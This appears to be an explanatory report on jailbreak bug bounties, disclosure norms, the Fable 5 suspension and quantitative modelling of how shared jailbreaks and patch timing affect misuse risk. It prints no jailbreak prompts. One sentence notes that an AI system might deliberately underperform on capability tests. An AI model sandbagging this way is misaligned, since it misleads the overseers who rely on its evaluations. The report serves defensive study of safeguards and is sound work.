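In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems but excluded jailbreaks, which it handles through private campaigns. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get answers to all five of its biology test questions without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which for the GPT-5.5 programme covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

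Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is similar. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats, and gives participants free access to a model for testing. Participants may say that they belong to the programme, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. Anthropic can publish the data they submit.

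Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, which it announced in June, has almost the opposite terms. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA. Researchers can publish their findings once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic provides an email address for reporting jailbreaks in general, because its public security bounty covers only infrastructure and code.

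Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, where they have them at all.

AI companies can also warn each other. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities, and weaknesses in their models, including jailbreaks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards or testing their own models.

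The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks. The Forum says the sharing has led to concrete improvements but gives no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how often a jailbreak reported to one company reaches the others. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the easiest to jailbreak of the four models FAR.AI tested, isn't among the six members. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership.

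Researchers from several universities have built FLARE-AI, a tool for sending one report to everyone affected by a flaw. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, although such a survey could easily miss the Forum's confidential exchange. Only two organisations, Google and the coordination centre CERT/CC, had forms that asked whether the finder had already made the flaw public or was about to. People who receive reports told the researchers that this information is critical for deciding what to fix first.

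Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in forms to notify a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. Their reporting system, FLARE-AI, requires only six fields and lets the finder choose who gets the report. Recipients can include CERT/CC, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts will review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

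FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, so the tool doesn't store reports centrally. Each recipient still has to keep its own copy safe.

### The argument over secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep an unpatched jailbreak secret, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs address a real danger. Secrecy about test questions and classifiers also makes sense, since this information could help an attacker prepare. Secrecy may make sense even after a patch, because a jailbreak that no longer works on one model may still work on another, or work again if reworded.

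The Frontier Model Forum says that companies also share less if they fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or losing ground to competitors. The Forum had to design its exchange to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

Confidential reports can remain useful long after the first patch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how the company checks that its GPT-6 Astra model resists jailbreaks found in earlier testing.

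Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly to indefinite secrecy. Under the older norms of computer security, researchers kept a flaw quiet for a few months while the company fixed it, and could meanwhile warn others who were affected. The bounty NDAs have no end date. They also leave it unclear whether a person whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may tell more than one of them. Anthropic has a more open policy for flaws it finds in other organisations' software. It generally aims to share details after 30 or 45 days, depending on severity, or after a patch.

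The critics also distrust how developers rate the severity of reports, often using unpublished criteria. A universal jailbreak embarrasses a company that advertises its safeguards, and a written record of it could help someone sue the company later. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release, but he and Barton-Cooper say companies still dispute the severity of findings and set their own timetable for fixing them.

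They propose that NDAs continue to cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They also want researchers to be free to tell governments and other affected developers about a jailbreak. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, notify all affected companies at the same time, and coordinate publication.

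This is a reasonable compromise. Developers' arguments for secrecy are strongest for withholding full prompts, particularly when a single answer could help someone build a weapon. They are much weaker for keeping other developers uninformed or barring a researcher from ever saying that a jailbreak existed. Some finders will also refuse an indefinite NDA and post the jailbreak on X instead, where attackers can get it before any patch.

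### The Fable 5 suspension

The Fable 5 case shows that a jailbreak can cause major disruption without being published. The jailbreak that led to the model's suspension came from Amazon researchers. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also spoke to US officials, though about advanced models in general rather than Anthropic.

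On 12 June, the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, offered to selected partners. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic complied but disputed the decision the same day. In a statement, it said that the government's letter did not explain the national security concern in detail, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so withdrawing models on this basis would stop almost all new releases.

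Anthropic said the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work and that weaker models could produce the same results. It also said that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose. The government may have had concerns it didn't make public. ITPro notes that the Pentagon had recently labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after public clashes over other issues, which makes it harder to tell how much the jailbreak influenced the decision.

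On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. These organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with its new classifier.

Anthropic and the government had no agreed measure of severity when the report arrived. Anthropic's draft scale, which came later, would probably have rated the finding as merely informational. With a shared scale, both sides would have asked from the start what an attacker could do with this jailbreak that was impossible with other available tools. But it might not have settled the dispute. Anthropic had already compared Fable 5 with other models by the day of the order, and the government would still have had to trust that comparison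 or make its own.

Treating a minor jailbreak as an emergency can also discourage people from reporting the next one. A month before the suspension, the Frontier Model Forum warned that companies will limit what they share if sharing exposes them to regulatory reporting requirements. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its newest model for 19 days may hesitate to tell anyone about a jailbreak in its own. Dismissing a universal jailbreak as minor and leaving it unpatched would be worse for the public.

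Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let it test the new safeguards. The company and the government still need to agree on which jailbreaks are significant.

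## What does a static risk model get wrong when attackers share methods?

When someone publishes a working jailbreak, everyone who copies it becomes more likely to succeed that same day. A static risk model can't show that jump because its probabilities stay fixed for the period it covers, often a year. The analyst has to pick one success rate for the whole period and usually assumes that attackers succeed or fail independently. Either choice can be wrong, and correcting the success rate doesn't correct the assumption of independence.

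Dependence has opposite effects at the AND and OR gates of a fault tree. At the AND gate, one attacker has to beat several safeguard layers, and an attempt is more likely to pass all of them if the layers tend to fail together. This is why a shared jailbreak in only 5% of attempts raised the invented chatbot's success rate 51-fold. At the OR gate, one success among many attackers is enough. If attackers tend to succeed together but their average success rate stays the same, the chance that anyone succeeds goes down, but any success is likely to come with many others.

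### Two hundred attempts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make 200 attempts on a model each year. In one version, every attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success. In the other, there is a 1% chance each year that a public jailbreak lifts every attempt to a 10% chance, and otherwise no attempt succeeds. Both versions have an average success rate of 0.1%, but they produce very different years:

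| | Independent attempts | Possible public jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one success | 18% | 1% |
| Average number of successes, if there are any | 1.1 | 20 |
| Chance of ten or more successes | less than one in a trillion | about 1% |

The expected number of successes equals the chance of at least one success multiplied by the average number of successes when there is at least one. If the expected number is fixed at 0.2 and successes come 20 at a time, the chance of any success is at most 1%.

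Which version is worse depends on the harm. If each success costs its victims $1 million, the expected loss is $200,000 a year in both. If one success would be a catastrophe and later ones would add little, the independent attempts are about 18 times as dangerous. But for a bank that can investigate only five frauds at once, the public jailbreak is worse, because it would overwhelm the bank about once a century, while independent attempts would almost never produce more than five successes in a year.

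### When sharing also raises the average

The comparison kept the average fixed by making every attempt fail unless the jailbreak was public. In practice, sharing usually adds to what attackers could already do. If each attempt keeps its 0.1% chance of success in years without a public jailbreak, and the chance of a public jailbreak is still 1%, the expected number of successes doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. The chance of at least one success rises only from 18% to 19%, so an analyst who looked only at that figure would barely notice the difference.

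A 1% chance of a public jailbreak is also probably too low for many models. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, although a jailbreak that is found may not become public. If the chance is 50%, the expected number of successes is 10.1 and the chance of at least one is 59%.

An analyst who used the 0.1% success rate from a quiet year would expect 0.2 successes and estimate an 18% chance of at least one. Both figures are far too low. An analyst who used the true average rate, 5.05%, would get the expected number right, but would overestimate the chance of at least one success, at almost 100%, if they treated the attempts as independent.

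Touzet and colleagues describe attackers trying to get phishing emails past an AI detector. The attackers learn from their first 100 failures when they design attempt 101, so treating the attempts as independent and identical would underestimate the risk that one eventually gets through. The 200-attempt example differs because it keeps the average chance of success fixed, while learning raises the chances of later attempts. Sharing speeds up this learning, since an attacker can learn from a stranger's success without going through the failures.

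### Putting the jailbreak in the tree

The most direct repair is to add a common-cause event to the fault tree, such as "a jailbreak that beats the safeguards becomes public". The analyst then calculates the tree twice, once with the event and once without it, and weights the two results by how likely each case is:

c × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] + (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

c is the chance that the jailbreak becomes public, n is the number of attempts, q is each attempt's chance of success with the jailbreak, and p is the chance without it. Setting c = 1%, n = 200, q = 10% and p = 0.1% gives the 19% above.

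All the attackers' branches have to share one copy of this event. If each branch has its own copy, the calculation treats them as 200 unrelated jailbreaks, and the chance of at least one success comes out at 33% instead of 19%. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) follow the same rule for attack paths in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They calculate the probability of an event shared by two paths directly, instead of combining the paths' totals as if the paths were separate.

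This repair makes the assumption about sharing visible, so other people can argue with it. But it requires numbers that are hard to get, because nobody has measured reach or how often a jailbreak becomes public. It also treats the event as either on or off for the whole year, even if the developer would patch the jailbreak within days.

### The beta-factor method

An analyst who suspects shared causes but can't list them can use the beta-factor method from reliability engineering. It assigns a fixed share, called beta, of each component's failures to causes that make all the components fail together, and treats the rest as independent.

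Take three safeguard layers that each miss 10% of attempts, and a beta of 0.1. One percentage point of each layer's misses comes from shared causes and the other nine are its own. The chance that an attempt gets past all three is

0.09³ + 0.01 = 0.0107

or about 1.1%, which is 11 times the 0.1% for independent layers. Nearly all of it comes from the shared part. With a beta of 0.1, the ten layers in the example from Dung and Mai would all fail together about once in 100 cases, not once in 10 billion.

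Engineers developed this method for hardware, such as backup pumps that share a power supply or a careless maintenance crew. They can estimate beta from failure records for similar equipment. Using one plant's value at another is somewhat reasonable because nobody is searching for a fault that stops every pump. People looking for jailbreaks are searching for that kind of fault, and they pass it on once they find it.

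Beta also changes as a jailbreak spreads, even if the layers stay the same. In the invented chatbot, each layer misses 10% of ordinary attempts and every attempt that uses the shared jailbreak. The beta that fits depends on how many attempts use it:

| Attempts using the shared jailbreak | Each layer's overall miss rate | Beta | Attempts that pass all three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 0.09 | 1.1% |
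| 5% | 14.5% | 0.34 | 5.1% |
| 20% | 28% | 0.71 | 20.1% |

A beta of 0.1 is therefore about right if 1% of attempts use the jailbreak and much too low if 20% do. Beta values taken from pumps or valves can't show which is the case. Using the same beta for every safeguard would also be wrong, because a copied prompt doesn't affect an identity check. An analyst could apply beta only to the text filters and multiply the result by the identity check's miss rate.

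The method also covers only the AND gate. Suppose attackers make 200 attempts against the three layers and beta is 0.1, which gives about 2.1 expected successes. If the shared cause affects each attempt separately, the chance of at least one success is 88%. If the shared cause is a single event with a 1% chance of letting all 200 attempts through, that chance falls to 14%. Beta is the same in both cases because it describes how many layers fail together and doesn't account for how many attackers benefit.

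### A shared node in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network, a diagram in which nodes are events or quantities and arrows run from causes to effects, can handle both gates. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its causes. The analyst can add a "public jailbreak" node with arrows to every text filter for every attacker. Once the state of that node is known, the remaining failures can be independent.

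If the jailbreak node is only yes or no, the network gives the same result as the common-cause event. The network is more useful when the node has more states, which could distinguish between a jailbreak that nobody has shared, one that a seller offers privately, and one that anyone can find. The node could also have an arrow to the number of attackers, since an easy method may attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried.

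An analyst can also update a network with evidence. In the earlier version with a 1% chance of a public jailbreak, an attempt succeeds 10% of the time with the jailbreak and 0.1% without it. If the analyst checks one attempt at random and finds that it succeeded, the probability that a jailbreak is public rises from 1% to about 50%, and the next attempt's chance of success rises from 0.2% to 5.1%. If a second random attempt also succeeded, the probability of a public jailbreak rises to 99%.

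How the analyst found the success matters a lot. A single success among all 200 attempts would be strong evidence against a public jailbreak, which would have produced about 20 successes. A model that assumes independent attempts and fixed success rates would keep the next attempt's chance of success at 0.2% in all of these cases.

When an analyst believes that two events tend to happen together but can't name the cause, they can use a copula, a function that keeps each event's own probability while controlling how often the two occur together. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues recommend a shared node for known causes and mention copulas for unknown ones, but they leave copulas out of their cyber example for simplicity.

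### The December 2025 models

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI and their collaborators published three companion papers on AI risk modelling. Touzet and colleagues made the general case, and the methodology paper set out the procedure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied that procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

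Each of the nine models estimates an expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change these quantities for ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

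The risk models leave out safeguards. They assume that attackers have complete access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by getting past its protections or by using a modified open-weight model. The cyber report considers multiplying by "capability accessibility", the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but omits this factor because people could still jailbreak leading models, which suggested that determined attackers could reach most capabilities.

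This amounts to giving every attacker a perfect jailbreak that never stops working, so sharing can't make the results any worse. That is nearly true for open-weight models. It is probably too pessimistic for the best-protected closed models, since FAR.AI's search in July 2026 found no universal jailbreak for two of the four it tested. The argument about determined attackers also may not cover amateurs who send phishing emails. They would probably need an open-weight model or a jailbreak shared by someone else.

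Adding an accessibility factor would make the models more realistic, but if the factor is an average, it could hide the effect of sharing. Suppose losses would be $100 million a year if all attackers had access, and the factor is 10%. The expected loss is $10 million a year whether one attacker in ten always has access or all of them have access in one year out of ten. In the second case, however, there are no losses in nine of the ten years and $100 million in losses in the other.

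The uncertainty ranges in these models wouldn't reveal the difference because, according to the methodology paper, they reflect experts' doubts about the average values, not variation from year to year. The cyber report acknowledges that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses will exceed a certain amount, and bunched successes would matter most for that probability.

Experts estimate the number of attackers and their success rate for different levels of AI performance on hacking tests. But a public jailbreak can change both while the AI's test scores stay the same. The methodology paper acknowledges that its models don't measure how the number of attackers varies with the probability of success, although a higher probability could be expected to attract more attackers.

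A model that ignores the link between the number of attackers and their success rate can underestimate even the expected loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attacker makes one attempt a year. Half of all years are quiet, with 100 attackers who succeed 1% of the time. In the other half, a public jailbreak raises the number of attackers to 300 and their success rate to 20%. The true average is 30.5 successes a year (1 in quiet years and 60 in the others). Multiplying the average number of attackers, 200, by the average of the two success rates, 10.5%, gives only 21.

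The models account for dependence most carefully within a single attack. Experts estimate each step's probability assuming the previous step succeeded. Test performance is a shared node, because a more capable AI can make several steps easier at once. The cyber report also describes a small case of reuse. An attacker who has found a way to move from one computer to another in a victim's network may be able to use it again, which makes later moves more likely to succeed. The researchers ask experts for one probability covering all the moves, and admit this is difficult to estimate.

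The risk models don't represent attackers who reuse someone else's method. They also don't connect the nine scenarios, although a universal jailbreak could help phishing gangs and ransomware groups in the same year. The methodology paper does discuss one source of error that would affect every risk model. If testers underestimate what AI systems can do, perhaps because a system deliberately performs badly, all the risk estimates will be too low. The paper leaves analyzing such common causes to future work.

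### Why the modellers simplified

Expert time was one of the main limits. The ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and reasons, followed by a discussion and a second round. This could take up to a month of part-time work. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to take part.

Data on attacks are also poor. Attackers rarely describe their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. A more detailed model would need more numbers than the evidence can support, and its precision could be misleading. The methodology paper notes that models of events over time need many quantities that researchers can rarely observe, and it calls a static network an "appropriate, pragmatic choice" for a one-year period with scarce data.

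These are good reasons for a first attempt, and the cyber report advises against using its exact figures to make decisions. They are less convincing reasons to leave out a public jailbreak altogether. A single yes-or-no node might need only a few extra estimates, such as the chance that a jailbreak becomes public and how that would change access and the number of attackers. Those estimates would be very rough, but leaving the node out assumes that publication makes no difference.

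### What the 2026 workshop left open

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, says that most current models assume their parameters are independent and that this assumption is "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Several of the report's authors also worked on the December 2025 papers, so some of its criticism applies to their own work.

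Without the assumption that parameters are independent, the analyst's work grows quickly as parameters are added. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be related, or 10 pairs for five parameters and 45 for ten. A Bayesian network needs fewer links if the analyst knows which causes matter, but a yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes can still need a table covering 1,024 combinations of those causes. Jackson and colleagues warn that estimates of dependence may be so uncertain that including them defeats the purpose.

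They are equally cautious about replacing static models. Analysts could add separate nodes for each period, add rules for how defenders respond to attacks, or simulate individual attackers and defenders. Clymer and colleagues' simulation is one attempt to represent change over time. But each addition requires estimating more parameters. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain a loop in which a jailbreak leads to a patch and the patch leads to a new jailbreak.

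The alternative is to keep the model static and update it often. The workshop didn't settle how often, but participants generally agreed that important new evidence should trigger updates in addition to scheduled ones. One suggested trigger is the failure of a core assumption, such as a public universal jailbreak in a model that assumes the safeguards work. But if collecting new expert estimates takes a month, the developer may patch the jailbreak before the update is ready. Analysts could avoid some of this delay by calculating the results in advance, both with and without a public jailbreak.

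It is also unclear whether current models overestimate or underestimate the risk. Workshop participants thought that many of them effectively give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm. But the December 2025 models assume full access, which pushes their risk estimates up.

Jackson and colleagues favour using several models with different assumptions, and having more confidence in a result when the models' results agree. But ten models that all treat attackers as independent could give similar results and still be wrong about the chance of a very bad year. Comparing models can show how much sharing changes the result only if at least one of them includes a public jailbreak.

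## How can spread and patching over time be put into the model?

A risk model that includes public jailbreaks needs an estimate of how often attackers have one that works. This depends on how often jailbreaks become public, how long each one works, and how fast it spreads before the patch. An analyst can combine these into one average for a static model. The average works well for some crimes, but it can be badly wrong for crimes that take weeks of work and for those that need only one answer from the AI.

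### How much of the time does a jailbreak work?

Suppose jailbreaks for a model become public at an average rate λ, and each works for a time τ, its exposure window. At any given moment, the jailbreaks that still work are those that became public within the last τ, so the expected number of them is λτ. If releases come at random and independently of each other, the chance that none works is e^(−λτ), and the chance that at least one works is

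1 − e^(−λτ)

If four jailbreaks appeared each year and each lasted 10 days (both invented figures), λτ would be 40/365, or about 0.11, and the chance would be about 10%. That comes to 38 days a year instead of 40, because windows sometimes overlap.

Releases may come in bunches, for instance just after a new model appears. If all four jailbreaks came out on the same day, attackers would have a working jailbreak for only 10 days of the year, or 2.7% of the time. The formula would then overstate that share, although attackers would have four jailbreaks to choose from during those 10 days.

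Engineers use the same kind of average for safety equipment that sits idle until an emergency. In their university lecture slides *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand interpret the average probability of failure as the share of time the equipment is out of action. They divide that time into the period before anyone notices a fault and the period spent repairing it, and an exposure window has the same two parts.

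One of their examples has two backup devices that technicians test once a year and take a month to repair. If the plant keeps running without protection during repairs, the repair time adds 57 times as much to the average failure probability as unnoticed faults do. If the operators shut the plant down for repairs, the repair time adds nothing. Similarly, an AI developer that has noticed a jailbreak can leave the model available or restrict access until the patch is ready.

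### Adding spread

Attackers can use a working jailbreak only if they know about it. Suppose the share of would-be attackers who have it starts at zero and grows by 10 percentage points a day, reaching 100% after 10 days. Over a ten-day window, that share averages 50%. About 10% of attempts happen while a jailbreak works, and on average half of those attackers have it, so about 5% of all attempts use a working jailbreak.

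If the developer patches each jailbreak after one day, a working jailbreak exists only about 1% of the time, and on average 5% of attackers have it during that time. About 0.05% of attempts then use a working jailbreak. Patching ten times as fast cuts that share by a factor of 100, because there are a tenth as many exposed days and a tenth as many attackers have the jailbreak on each of those days.

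These shares can go straight into the invented chatbot, whose three layers let through 0.1% of ordinary attempts and every attempt that uses the shared jailbreak:

| | Ten-day window | One-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Time with a working jailbreak | 10% | 1% |
| Average reach during the window | 50% | 5% |
| Attempts with a working jailbreak | 5% | 0.05% |
| Overall success rate | 5.1% | 0.15% |
| Successes per 1,000 attempts | 51 | 1.5 |

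The overall success rate falls only 34-fold, because ordinary attempts still succeed as often. With one-day windows, these attempts account for most of the successes, so improving the layers becomes worthwhile again. Cutting each layer's miss rate from 10% to 1% made almost no difference when 5% of attempts used the shared jailbreak, but with one-day windows it reduces the success rate from 0.15% to 0.05%.

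As long as reach stays below 100% and windows rarely overlap, the share of attempts with a working jailbreak is roughly

λgτ² / 2

where g is the daily growth in reach. Because τ is squared, the average window isn't enough to calculate the share. If half the jailbreaks last two days and half last 18, the average is still 10 days, but the share rises from about 5% to about 7%. The slow patches account for 98% of it. A developer that publishes only its average time to fix could therefore make its exposure look smaller than it is.

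Repair times for ordinary software are similarly uneven. *Aftershock* (2026) reports how long flaws in Linux, the software at the core of Android phones, stayed open in Android after Linux developers had fixed them. Across 201 combinations of a flaw and a monthly release of Android's core software, the median delay was 21.5 days, but a quarter were still open after 60 days. For eight combinations involving Google's Pixel phones, the median was 181 days. A developer patching a model on its own servers mostly avoids this kind of delay in passing on an existing fix, but an analyst should still ask for the full range of repair times.

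### Does the shape of the spread matter?

Steady growth is convenient for arithmetic but probably not very realistic. If people mostly get a jailbreak from others who have it, spread starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as it runs out of new people. A logistic curve describes this pattern. Reach R grows at a rate of

kR(1 − R)

where k measures how readily people pass the jailbreak on.

The Bass curve, which the marketing researcher Frank Bass developed to predict sales of new products, adds people who hear about something from a public source, such as a forum post or news article. Its growth rate is

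(p + qR)(1 − R)

where p is the pull of the public source and q is the effect of copying from others.

The comparison below uses invented values chosen so that all three curves reach 50% on day five. The logistic curve starts at 1%, and the Bass curve uses p = 0.1 and q = 0.15 per day.

| | Steady growth | Logistic | Bass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach after 1 day | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Reach after 10 days | 100% | 99% | 82% |
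| Average over the first day | 5% | 1.6% | 5% |
| Average over 10 days | 50% | 50% | 47% |
| Effect of patching in 1 day instead of 10 | 100-fold fall | 300-fold fall | 90-fold fall |

The choice of curve hardly changes the result for a ten-day window, but changes it by a factor of three for a one-day window. This is because the logistic curve has barely begun to rise after one day.

A jailbreak that reaches its whole audience at once is much harder to contain. If 30% of attackers see a popular post within minutes and nobody else does, the average reach is 30% however long the patch takes, so patching ten times as fast cuts exposure only tenfold. The same applies to a paid service that adds a new jailbreak for all its customers on the same day.

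Nobody has measured these curves for real attackers. Shen and colleagues found an average delay of 23 days between forums and prompt-collecting websites, which suggests that spread between communities takes weeks, though spread within one forum could take hours. Until better data exist, an analyst should run the model with both a slow start and an immediate jump and check whether the conclusion holds in both cases.

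### Why averaging each layer first gives the wrong answer

Time averages can also cause errors at an AND gate. Reliability engineers encounter this problem with backup parts that develop hidden faults. Here, λ is a part's failure rate and T is the time between tests, which find and repair any fault.

The chance that a part has failed starts at zero after each test and climbs to about λT just before the next, so it averages λT/2. An analyst who averages two identical parts separately and multiplies the results gets

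(λT/2)² = λ²T²/4

But if technicians test both parts at the same time, both are most likely to have failed just before the next test. At a time t after the test, the chance that both have failed is (λt)². The average of that over the whole interval is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λ²t² dt = λ²T²/3

The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), a guide from an industry group concerned with safety equipment, derives that the correct average for two parts is a third higher than the product of their separate averages. The gap widens with more parts. For three parts, the correct average is a quarter of the peak value, while multiplying the separate averages gives an eighth, according to MathPages' *Average Product of Sawtooth Functions*.

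Safeguard layers can go stale in the same way. Suppose the miss rate of each of the invented chatbot's three layers rises steadily from zero just after an update to 20% just before the next, as attackers learn its weak points. Each layer's miss rate averages 10%, and multiplying the three averages gives 0.1%. But if the developer updates all three layers on the same day, the average rate at which all three miss an attempt is 0.2³/4, or 0.2%. This is twice the product of the averages, even if the layers are independent at every moment, because they are all weakest at the same time.

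Spacing out the updates makes joint failure less likely. With two parts, testing one halfway between the other's tests reduces the average chance of joint failure to 5λ²T²/24, slightly below the product of the two parts' average chances of failure. The 61508 Association's guide also recommends that technicians who find a fault in one part check the others for the same cause. Likewise, an AI developer could test any prompt that gets past one filter against all the others. Staggering makes sense only for routine updates, though, since a developer shouldn't delay a patch for a known jailbreak to keep to a schedule.

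This correction is small compared with the effect of sharing. Stale layers double the success rate of attacks on the chatbot, while a shared jailbreak in 5% of attempts raises it 51-fold. Shared causes can also dominate hardware failures. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a system needs two of its three sensors to work. Only 10% of each sensor's failures have a shared cause, but shared causes contribute about 87% of the system's average failure probability.

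### A model based on attackers' time

Clymer and colleagues build time into their risk estimate differently. Their safety case, a structured argument that an AI system's risk stays below a set level, uses an "uplift model" to estimate how much expected damage the AI assistant adds.

The expected damage per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates the expected damage with and without the assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

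Safeguards stretch the curve p(t), because an attacker who gets the same answers has the same chance of success but must also spend time evading safeguards. Testers who try to break the safeguards provide an estimate of this delay, and experts estimate most of the other quantities.

In an invented example, ten people a year attempt a crime that takes 200 answers from an AI model, and each can use ten a day. Without safeguards, each person's chance of success climbs steadily to 30% over 20 days and then stays there. With safeguards, the climb takes 200 days. Nine of the ten give up after 20 days, and the tenth gives up after 80. Without the AI model, each would have a 1% chance of success.

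| | Average chance of success | Expected successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 0.1 | – |
| Assistant with safeguards | 3.9% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Universal jailbreak available to all | 30% | 3 | 2.9 |

A universal jailbreak makes the assistant ten times as harmful in this example, mainly by giving impatient attackers time to finish.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their uplift model. They accept that some are false but say a developer can make all of them cautious. They assume, for example, that the number of attempts is fixed and that attempts are spread evenly over the year. They also assume that attackers need at least two weeks to succeed, and that the assistant affects the risk only by changing how long the work takes.

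The uplift model also treats attempts as independent. This matters less than it would in a fault tree, because the model calculates only an expected total, which depends on the average chance of success and not on whether successes cluster.

The average itself may be wrong, because testers who search for their own jailbreaks take much longer than attackers who copy one. Clymer and colleagues therefore have testers keep working after the model's release and let them search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. They also simulate what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared.

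### Simulating a release

The simulation starts attempts at random times over the model's period of use and follows each one day by day. Until the jailbreak is released, an attacker's chance of success rises along the slow curve for a model with safeguards. On that day, the simulation moves the attacker to the point on the fast curve with the same chance of success. The attacker keeps the progress already made and works faster from then on.

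In the invented example, someone 60 days into an 80-day attempt has a 9% chance of success. Reaching 9% without safeguards would have taken six days, so the jailbreak moves the attacker to day six of the fast curve. After another 14 days, the chance is 30%. Without the jailbreak, the chance would have been 12% when the attacker gave up on day 80.

For each day, the program adds up the expected damage from attempts that end that day and expresses the total as an annual rate. Averaging many runs gives a curve that rises after the release and then levels off. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable threshold. Their hypothetical developer promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month of identifying the danger, so the safety case holds.

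The delay arises because attackers need time to use their new advantage. Its length depends heavily on the inputs, which Clymer and colleagues describe as highly uncertain. In the invented example, most attackers work for only 20 days. If the acceptable level is one success a year, the risk passes that level four and a half days after the release, so a one-month response would be much too slow.

The developer's month also starts when the developer identifies the danger, not when the jailbreak appears. A three-month delay therefore leaves two months to notice the jailbreak, which may be enough for one on Reddit but not for one that a seller keeps on a private server.

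The simulated release is harsher than a real one in one respect, because every attacker gets the jailbreak at the same moment. In the invented example, if reach instead grows by 10 percentage points a day, the risk passes the threshold after nine and a half days rather than four and a half.

The simulation also has no patch. It measures how long the developer has to respond, but doesn't model the fall in risk after a response. Attackers keep the answers they have already received, so the risk would stay above its old level until attempts already under way when the patch arrived had ended. An analyst could add a patch fairly easily by moving attackers back to the slow curve without taking away their progress.

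### What if the release attracts more attackers?

Clymer and colleagues assume that a public jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. This assumption is probably the weakest part of the simulation for crimes that many people would commit if they became easy. If news of the jailbreak tripled the number of attempts in the invented example, expected successes would level off at nine a year instead of three.

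Timing can matter more than the number of attackers. Suppose the developer patches the jailbreak after 30 days. If the ten attempts are spread evenly over the year, the expected number of successes in those 30 days is about 0.18. But attackers who expect a patch have a reason to hurry. If all ten start within ten days of the release, each has time to reach a 30% chance of success, and the expected number rises to three, about 17 times as many with the same number of attackers.

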